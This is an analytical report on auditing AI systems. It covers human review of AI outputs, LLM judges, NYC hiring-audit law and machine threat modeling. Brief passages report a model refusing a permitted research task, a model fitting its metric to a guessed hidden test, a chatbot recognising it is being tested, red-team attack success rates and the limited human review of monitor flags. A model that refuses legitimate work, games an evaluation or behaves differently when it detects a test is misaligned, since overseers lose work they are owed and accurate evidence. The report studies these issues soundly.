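Experiments can test whether human review improves accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, roughly as a reviewer does in an audit.

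People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative figure means the combination did worse than the better of the two.

| Results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
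| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The loss became a gain when people were already better than the AI. There may also have been a gain in creation tasks, but it is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

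One study in the collection shows the pattern with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

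Generative AI hasn't much changed the average result of combining people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task, which fits the case for dividing audit work, but the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. These findings also rest on limited human checking, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of their automated review.

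Both averages combine experiments with very different results, and they don't predict what will happen in any one audit. The comparison also sets a high standard, since an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. But grading transcripts is a decision task, and if an LLM judge grades them better than the reviewer does, giving the reviewer the final decision will probably make the grades worse. As models improve, this will apply to more of the audit.

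### People checking the work of language models

More recent experiments show which mistakes get past reviewers. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those of real language models.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. A similar reviewer of the bank's chatbot might notice a wrong interest rate but not an answer that misapplies the rule on creditworthiness. Participants who had to correct every figure they rejected made fewer rejections, but they were no less accurate overall. A bonus for the most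 accurate made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

These participants were online workers, not auditors, but people with relevant skills also miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python use an AI agent to write short programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

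Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer saying they are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

Showing reviewers more of the AI's work may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of an agent's steps. A display focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much.

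### Rejecting sound advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, studied this in highly experienced financial auditors. The auditors had to assess management's discount rate, the figure that converts expected future income into a present value. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told them so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were always the same, but some auditors learned that the specialist had relied heavily on AI.

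Before reading the advice, the auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. Those who wrote about their weakest skills, which often included data analysis and IT, gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent. The effect disappeared among those who wrote about their strongest skills. Peecher and colleagues conclude that some resistance to AI is a way of protecting professional self-respect.

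The experiment shows that distrust of AI can make an auditor less sceptical of the client. The specialist had warned against management's figure, so auditors who discounted the warning were more likely to accept the figure. The experiment doesn't show how often auditors react this way without the writing exercise.

Laypeople can make a similar mistake. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants in an online experiment with 373 people wrongly rejected AI judgments that were confident and accusatory. A flag from an LLM judge is also a kind of accusation, and a reviewer who dismisses flags too readily will throw out real failures along with false alarms.

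### What a reviewer of flags can't find

Even a perfect reviewer can only judge what the software shows them. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts from the bank's chatbot, and 50 of them contain real failures. The LLM judge flags 40 of these, along with 38 harmless transcripts. A reviewer who reads only the 78 flagged transcripts can remove the 38 false alarms but cannot find the other 10 failures, which are among the 922 unflagged transcripts.

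Reviewing the flags can even turn a right result into a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot passes if no more than 4.5% of transcripts contain failures. The true rate is 5%, so it should fail, and it does fail on the judge's raw figure of 7.8%. A perfect review of the flags lowers the figure to 4%, so the chatbot passes. A less careful reviewer who also dismissed a few real failures would lower it further.

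Reading some unflagged transcripts helps, but the auditor can learn little from a small sample. If they read 100 of the 922 at random, they should find about one failure, and they have a 32% chance of finding none. If they find exactly one, the best estimate is nine failures among all the unflagged transcripts, but anything from one to nearly 50 would be plausible. The chatbot's true failure rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 10 missing failures, the auditor would have to read 238 unflagged transcripts and recognise any failure among them.

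*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses figures from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Even excellent reviewers can't say much about the records that the monitors did not flag.

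### Whether better designs work

Defenders of human review reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed review, in which people see the machine's answer first, get no feedback and read only what the machine flags. They propose several improvements, some much better supported than others.

Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The drawback is that reviewers must make the first judgment without help, as *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out.

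*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people would catch errors made by an LLM judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, and then saw the judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. The reviewers noticed 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores.

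The experts missed more than half the planted errors but rarely adopted them. They changed their own score in 21% of the 312 cases, and only 17% of those changes, about 11 cases, moved towards the false score. Committing to a score beforehand probably protected them, but no comparison group saw the judge's scores first. The same reluctance to change a score could make reviewers ignore good advice. The judge noticed that a biology video, which all 12 experts had initially accepted, put DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle.

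**Seeded errors.** An auditor can plant known errors among the machine's results and count how many the reviewers catch. Dong and colleagues obtained their 44% figure this way, and a certifier could test its own staff similarly. The figure may overstate reviewers' ability, because the researchers left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues more broadly that seeded errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

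It is less clear that seeding makes reviewers more careful. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if alertness fades that quickly, an occasional planted error won't keep reviewers alert. Feedback looks more promising, since participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. But everyone got the same feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

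The case for randomly sampling unflagged items rests mainly on arithmetic, and it is strong as long as the human grades are good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human grades to correct a biased LLM judge. The method takes the judge's average grade over all items and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades (human minus judge) in the sample.

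For the bank's chatbot, a random sample of 200 from all 1,000 transcripts would contain, on average, 7.6 false alarms and 2 missed failures. The correction is (2 − 7.6)/200, or −2.8 percentage points, which brings the judge's 7.8% down to the true 5%. The corrected figure would vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a study of AI tools for brain imaging, researchers checked a random 20% of the automated grades by hand and confirmed 261 of 272. None of the 11 disagreements reversed a finding that the evidence supported a claim. But they compared each item with the machine's recorded verdict, so automation bias may have raised the agreement. Grading the sample without seeing those verdicts would have been a stronger test.

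Evidence for setting a minimum review time is weaker. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defect after they found it. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants did better when the analysis controlled for other differences.

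A time budget can still show that a claimed review couldn't have happened. At five minutes each, the 78 flags and 238 unflagged transcripts would take about 26 hours to read. If the certifier allowed one working day, the reviewer skipped or skimmed most of them.

The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the machine's answer, is easy to count but reveals little unless we know who was right. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, experts changed their scores almost as often after seeing a sound score from the judge (17%) as after a planted error (21%). The reviewer who removes all 38 false alarms from the bank's 78 flags has an override rate of 49%. That looks diligent, but the reviewer has still missed 10 failures. A target for overrides could also encourage reviewers to reject sound results. The rate is more informative when measured on items with known answers.

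Large audit firms were not collecting this sort of evidence when the FRC gathered information on their automated tools in 2024. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), the six largest firms all tested tools before using them, but afterwards they mostly counted how many audit teams used each one, typically for licensing purposes, and one firm set usage targets. The FRC encouraged the firms to measure the effect on audit quality, so their practice may have improved since.

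## Whether machines can decide what to audit and which threats to test

The four views differ on who or what should plan an audit, and this matters because a reviewer can't make up for a test that nobody ran. Defenders of declared criteria want people to decide what an audit covers, and ETSI gives that job to the provider's own organisation. Park and colleagues let software propose the attacks. UKAS and DAkkS keep AI out of the final decision but don't bar it from helping to plan the tests.

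Planning an audit involves setting its boundary, listing the ways the system could do harm, and choosing which of them to test with the money available. Whether a machine can take over any of this depends largely on whether anyone could tell if it did the job badly. Researchers can compare a list of threats with known faults, and they can count the findings from a set of tests if they agree on what counts as a finding. A boundary is harder to check because leaving something out isn't necessarily an error. An audit of a bank's chatbot can leave out the staff who take over stalled conversations, as long as no one presents its conclusion as covering them.

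### Boundaries under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to hiring tools that replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules in three situations: when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

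Suppose two firms buy the same software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and the CV 30% each. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and the CV 30% each. Only the first firm needs an audit, even if the software disadvantages the same applicants at both.

Each employer makes this classification itself. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and some employers claim theirs fall outside the final version.

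Employers have published few audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours on a wider search and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

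Published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results. The researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes suspected that employers withhold unfavourable ones, because a lawyer may see ignoring the law as less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

Even a published audit covers little. The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor can follow it exactly and still miss discrimination based on age or disability. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, and in one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

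Applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the calculation, which can matter more than the choice of metric. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and the ratio about 0.53. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2.

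Some information of this kind was missing in 83% of the audits. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the same worst-case assumption to the published ratios, 70% could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", and an audit based only on test data marked every result green.

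HireVue, which sells software for video interviews and job assessments, announced in a January 2021 press release that an outside auditor, ORCAA, had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. ORCAA had examined only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, so its findings did not cover the company's other products. HireVue's tools also appear in the Local Law 144 audits. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same underlying analyses, which the rules on pooling may allow. A rejected JetBlue applicant would learn little from these reports about how JetBlue uses the tool.

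An audit's scope can be narrow even when the auditors are highly critical of the company. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a report from the German Marshall Fund think tank, describes the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned and published in 2020. The audit was scathing but covered only the United States, at a time when critics were also attacking the company's human rights record in other countries.

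### What the comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

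These were human failures, and software could probably have prevented some of them. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate didn't match the applicant numbers beside it, an error a short script would catch. A language model could search thousands of employers' websites for missing audits and notices.

But the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A program can't classify a tool it has no record of. Hiring records could show how closely an employer's decisions follow the software's score. A machine could analyse those records well, but somebody needs the legal power to demand them. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees, which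 may give a better idea of what the present boundary leaves out.

### Borrowing a method from sustainability reporting

Companies that report on sustainability have a similar problem, because they can't cover every environmental and social topic. Many use a materiality assessment, in which they ask people with a stake in the company which topics matter most, rank the answers and concentrate on the topics near the top.

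In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis from Delft, Sewandono (2023) adapted this method to scope AI audits. AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm had told Sewandono that they took questions from several published frameworks and struggled to decide which were relevant. Sewandono merged fourteen frameworks into one general set of questions on topics such as privacy, fairness and accountability. The auditor gets to know the system, chooses whose perspective to take, asks stakeholders to rank the topics, and turns the highest-ranked topics into audit questions.

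Sewandono tried the method in a mock audit of Public Eye, a system that monitors crowds in Amsterdam. Taking the perspective of the people being observed led to questions about privacy, transparency and fairness, while the city's crowd managers might have cared more about accuracy. The trial showed that an auditor can carry out the method, but it did not show that the method produces a better scope than an experienced auditor would choose without it.

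The method makes the choice of scope easier to inspect, because readers can see who ranked what, but someone still has to make that choice. Suppose 100 of the bank's customers score how important it is to test whether its chatbot encourages people with gambling problems to borrow again. The five who have such a problem give it 5 out of 5, and the other 95 give it 2. The average is 2.15 if each customer counts equally and 3.5 if each group does. With a cut-off at 3, the topic stays in the audit only if the groups count equally. A program can calculate both averages, but it can't determine which is the right one to use.

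Having a language model play the customers would be cheaper still. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which concerns simulated answers to surveys of security experts, warns against treating such answers as a consensus or as the views of a population. That risk seems greater for people who rarely appear in risk assessments. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that existing frameworks largely overlook those who suffer the harm. Simulated customers could make an audit appear to include these people when nobody has consulted them. They may still help an auditor prepare interviews, because a model can suggest groups the auditor hadn't thought of asking.

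### Listing the ways a system could do harm

Most research on machine-made threat lists comes from computer security. A common method there, STRIDE, sorts threats into six types: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and considers which of the six could occur at each point.

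People were still clearly better than machines at identifying threats in 2025. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, which six tools had produced for two applications with biometric login, with lists that represented the work of human novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to those on the lists, but the tools did poorly overall and were weakest on expert-level threats. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the underlying model's ability.

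Scoring a machine by its agreement with people, though, gives it no credit for a real threat that the people missed. It isn't rare for a model to go beyond the human list. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) used a language model to extract attacks, defences and preventive measures from studies of mobile networks. A high proportion of the items that matched the human list matched it closely, and the model also produced 125 items that weren't on it. Extracting threats from published studies is easier than foreseeing them, but a benchmark that used the human list as its answer key would have counted all 125 as errors.

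Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a different answer key, the faults that security trainers deliberately build into applications for students to find. They gave two tools the diagrams and descriptions of two such applications, without the list of faults. One was ThreMoLIA, which they developed and which uses a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5. The other was the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, an older program that derives threats from a fixed library. An expert then judged which of the known faults matched a threat on each tool's list.

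The larger application is a fictional bank with an AI customer support assistant, so it is a fair stand-in for the bank with the credit chatbot.

| Tool and material supplied | Known faults found in the bank application (of 63) |
|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, the two lists above combined | 58 |
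| Microsoft tool | 35 |

Across both applications, ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of 70 faults, and the Microsoft tool's covered 39. ThreMoLIA found all ten faults in the bank's AI assistant, while the Microsoft tool found none. Of the bank's other 53 faults, ThreMoLIA found 48 and the Microsoft tool found 35.

The version with more documentation found four faults that the version with less had missed, but it missed six that the other had found. An auditor who relies on a single list may therefore miss threats that the same model would have listed with slightly different input. Running a model several times and combining the lists takes little effort and seems worth doing, whoever makes the final decision.

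The comparison doesn't show that the model beats people, because no human team took part. It also didn't count false threats, so a tool could do well by listing everything. A more basic limit for AI audits is that the answer key contains security faults, where the software does something its designers would not have wanted. If the bank's chatbot steers poor customers towards expensive loans, it may be doing what the bank intended. Someone would have to decide that this danger is a fault before it could be included in a set of planted faults.

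### False threats, empty completeness and missing context

Language models can invent threats that don't apply to the system they are analysing. *ThreatForest* (2026), a program that draws up attack trees (diagrams of the steps towards an attacker's goal), guards against this in three ways. It ties its analysis to evidence from the system's code, rejects threats to components that don't exist, and asks a human expert to flag false positives. The expert's job is manageable because each listed threat can be compared with the system, but the list doesn't show which threats the program missed.

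The program's designers also graded its output with a panel of language models, and they acknowledge that such a panel can share the blind spots of the model it grades. A judge model from a different family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the ratings. That agreement makes arbitrary grades less likely, but models trained on much the same public literature could still overlook the same threat.

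An analysis can also look complete and still miss hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, a method in which the analyst starts from the losses to avoid, identifies the hazards that lead to them, and considers how each control action in the system could be unsafe. In one analysis, the software created 156 slots for unsafe actions, filled every one, linked each to at least one hazard and derived at least one safety constraint from each. The paper calls this chain "closed by construction" because the program creates the slots and links itself, so a full count doesn't rule out a hazard that never entered the analysis. In a separate comparison of models from five vendors, thoroughness varied by a factor of more than three. An auditor who saw only the least thorough model's output would find nothing in it to indicate that anything was missing.

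Models make a different kind of error when they miss context, such as what an attacker could do next. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested language models on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE types. Almost all the models classified eavesdropping on a link inside a base station as information disclosure only. But the link is also unprotected against alteration, so an eavesdropper may go on to tamper with messages or impersonate someone. Stronger models may well avoid this error now.

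Another disagreement in the same study is less clearly about ability. One threat involved a malicious network component that obtains users' private data. The researchers had classified it from the user's point of view, while the models classified it from the component's. A model can take either point of view if clearly instructed, but whoever gives the instruction must first decide whose harm the exercise is about. *ECHO* (2025) similarly says that people can't anticipate AI harms without considering both the field of use and the role of the person affected.

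A poor list can also look convincing. *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on threat-modeling specialist Adam Shostack's site, Shostack + Friends Blog, criticizes a chatbot's threat model for a small web application. The chatbot's list of "assets at risk" mixed things worth stealing with methods of attack and their consequences, which made it hard to act on. The post calls the result just credible enough to persuade a non-expert. This is one expert's view of one answer to a short prompt, on a site that also sells threat-modeling training. But it does identify the person most at risk, an auditor who knows too little about threat modeling to notice the flaws.

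Together, the studies give stronger support for using machines to add to the list of threats than for letting them decide when it is complete. Auditors may benefit from writing down their own threats first, since seeing machine suggestions early can narrow people's ideas.

### Choosing tests when the goal is measurable

Once there is a list, the auditor has to decide how to spend a limited budget on it. The best evidence that machines can do this comes from AI research rather than auditing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models decide which experiments to run. It used eight open-ended tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under evaluation described an experiment, a coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The coding agent was the same in every run, and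 each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same budget and coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a given score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would need just under nine. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

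Part of an audit poses a similar problem. If the auditor has defined a privacy leak and can run up to 1,000 test conversations to find leaks, the results of each round should guide the next. A model that chooses experiments better than the best of several specialists will probably also choose these conversations better than most auditors. Insisting that a human choose them could make the audit less thorough.

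However, the result depends on having a clear target. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with a quick and reliable score. For four of them, they also made a version that hid the scoring method. On that version, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen as much. In almost every run, the models built their own measure of success, and Opus 5.0 often built its measure from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. In an audit, such a guess would be an operationalization that nobody had approved.

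In the experiment's strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, but Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An auditing agent that did the same would use too little of its budget on repeats. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the missing result as missing data. If an agent refuses to test for a danger in an audit, someone has to notice that the danger remains untested.

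The experiment offers little support for the idea that only people will think of a new test. A language model graded 540 of the models' submissions for novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but it found none among the experts' submissions either.

### Choosing between different harms

Jaffe and Sherburn include picking problems worth solving in their definition of research taste, but say that TasteVal doesn't measure it. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to this skill with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Because there was no outcome to check the answers against, Anthropic used experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key and concentrated on cases where they agreed. Even so, it estimates that human researchers agree with the key only 77% of the time. This method can't supply a correct answer where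 experts are evenly split.

An auditor has the same difficulty whenever one budget has to cover different kinds of harm. The bank's chatbot might coach applicants to overstate their income in one test conversation out of 10, and encourage a customer with a gambling problem to borrow again in one out of 200. The auditor would then find about 100 failures by using all 1,000 conversations to test for coaching, and about five by using them all to test how the chatbot treats customers with a gambling problem.

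An agent told to find as many failures as possible would ignore the gamblers. If one gambling failure counts as much as 10 coaching failures, testing coaching still scores higher, by 100 to 50. At a weight of 30, testing gambling scores higher, by 150 to 100, and at 20 the two are equal. A real auditor would split the budget, since the hundredth example of a coaching failure adds little, but the split would still depend on the weight. Software can usefully calculate that the answer changes at 20. More test conversations would make the two failure rates more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the right weight is above or below 20.

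People have no special way to measure this either. They may disagree, or change their minds after meeting a customer who lost a house. A model trained on many texts about gambling and debt might even suggest a more considered weight than a tired auditor would. The case for having a human choose rests on accountability, not accuracy. Someone will bear the harm that the audit leaves untested, and that person can reasonably ask who decided to leave it out and by what right.

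### Where the line will move and where it won't

Much of what auditors now do in planning depends on skill. They name the threats to a known design, notice that eavesdropping can lead to tampering, and try to find as many failures as possible on a fixed budget, and someone can check the results of each task. Machines have improved quickly at such work, so a rule that reserves it for people on the grounds that they do it better will need frequent review.

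A model may become very good at predicting whether a court would rule that the bank's chatbot assesses creditworthiness. But even a correct prediction has no legal force, and the bank remains responsible for the classification it adopts. A capable model could also help an employer avoid Local Law 144. If the employer asked for weights that keep its hiring software just outside the law, the model would soon arrive at something like 30% for the software's score and 40% for the interview.

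The most serious argument for letting a machine set an audit's boundary is that people with a stake in the result set it badly. New York's employers decided whether the law covered them, and the public got very few audits. A program with no stake might draw a wider and fairer boundary than the company under audit. That is a good reason to take the choice away from the company, but an independent auditor, a regulator or the people affected could make it instead. A program would also need instructions about what to treat as harm, and whoever wrote them would already have made most of the choice. A legislature could still adopt a model's ranking of harms, but the legislature would then have made the choice, and voters could hold it to account.

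For the bank's chatbot, software could draft the list of threats, propose how to divide the 1,000 conversations, and show how the division changes with the weight given to each harm. A named person who doesn't work for the bank would approve the boundary and the weights. The audit report would list the dangers nobody tested, so a debt adviser reading it could see whether they included harm to customers with gambling problems.

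## Whether machines can interpret ambiguous results

Even well-chosen tests produce transcripts and scores that can support more than one conclusion. In an audit of the bank's credit chatbot, this ambiguity could take four forms.

| Source of doubt | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A reply is harmful only in context | The chatbot tells a woman to speak to an adviser before she applies | Her finances, and a rule that separates prudence from discouragement |
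| The score is close to the limit | The failure rate is 4.6% and the limit is 4.5% | More conversations, and a rule on who gets the benefit of the doubt |
| The model may have recognised the test | The chatbot refuses to help an applicant overstate their income, after noting in its reasoning that the applicant looks simulated | Tests that the model can't tell from real use |
| The fault may lie in the test | The chatbot quotes the wrong loan limit because the simulated customer gave two different incomes | Repairing the test and running it again |

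### How an LLM judge works

To use an LLM judge, an auditor writes a rubric that describes what counts as a failure and usually includes some borderline examples. The judge model receives the rubric and a transcript, writes a short explanation and returns a score, which may be a yes or no, a number on a scale or a category. Other software adds up the scores. The explanation helps a person check the score, but may not reflect how the model arrived at the score.

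Commercial tools already automate more than scoring. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe their company's agent, which chooses attacks, runs them, applies some of its more than 130 scorers and sorts the findings by severity. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, about 85% of its attacks succeeded, and the operator wrote no code. Such a rate depends on the scorers as well as the attacks, since counting half-useful answers as successes raises it.

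To validate a judge, people grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and the auditor compares the two sets of grades. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which the grades match, but it can be very misleading when failures are rare.

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the judge flagged 40 of the 50 real failures and 38 harmless transcripts. Its grades were right for 952 transcripts, so its raw agreement with perfect human graders would be 95.2%. A program that passed every transcript without reading it would reach 95.0%.

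Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the people and the judge graded at random, each at their usual rate. The people fail 5% of transcripts and the judge fails 7.8%, so p_e is 0.05 × 0.078 + 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88. Kappa is about 0.60 for the judge and exactly 0 for the program that passes everything.

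Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with the share of failures in the sample. Suppose the same judge, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of harmless transcripts, grades a set in which half the transcripts are failures. Raw agreement falls to 88%, but kappa rises to 0.76. An auditor should therefore report the judge's two error rates along with any single agreement figure.

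Estimating those error rates takes a lot of human grading. A random sample of 200 transcripts would contain only about 10 failures. If the judge caught eight of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. To estimate a rate of 80% to within 10 points, the auditor would need about 62 failures, which means grading about 1,240 transcripts at random. The auditor can grade fewer transcripts by sampling suspicious-looking ones at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for this.

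### Agreement with experts and among experts

Human graders disagree too, so a model's agreement with experts means little until we know how often experts agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. If each answer has an even chance of winning, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.62.

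GPT-4 was also inconsistent in a way that agreement figures may not show. When Zheng and colleagues gave it two similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models are probably more consistent, but the test is easy to repeat with any new judge.

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues asked physicians whether a chatbot's answers met particular criteria, such as advising emergency care when a patient needed it. They also measured how closely GPT-4.1 and individual physicians agreed with other physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. A general model from 2025 was therefore already about as reliable as a qualified person at grading against a written criterion.

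Human disagreement also limits what validation can prove. Suppose every yes-or-no question has a right answer, and two equally accurate experts make their mistakes independently. If they agree 81% of the time, each must be right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with either expert only about 89% of the time, and an auditor who treated one expert's labels as the truth would count that expert's mistakes as the judge's.

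But some disagreements have no right answer. One grader may think that sending a woman to an adviser is prudent, while another sees a hurdle that men didn't face. To distinguish such disagreements from noise, an auditor can have each grader regrade 50 of their old transcripts a few weeks later. If graders often reverse their own grades, the problem is mostly noise, and more graders or a clearer rubric should reduce it. If graders are consistent with themselves but still disagree with each other, they probably have different ideas of what discouragement is.

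A majority vote would hide that difference, and so would a judge trained to predict the majority. NIST's ARIA programme, which tests AI in realistic settings, keeps more of the detail. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it combines expert annotation with feedback from the people who tried the system, and evaluators can examine the parts of the overall score.

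### Related models and shared errors

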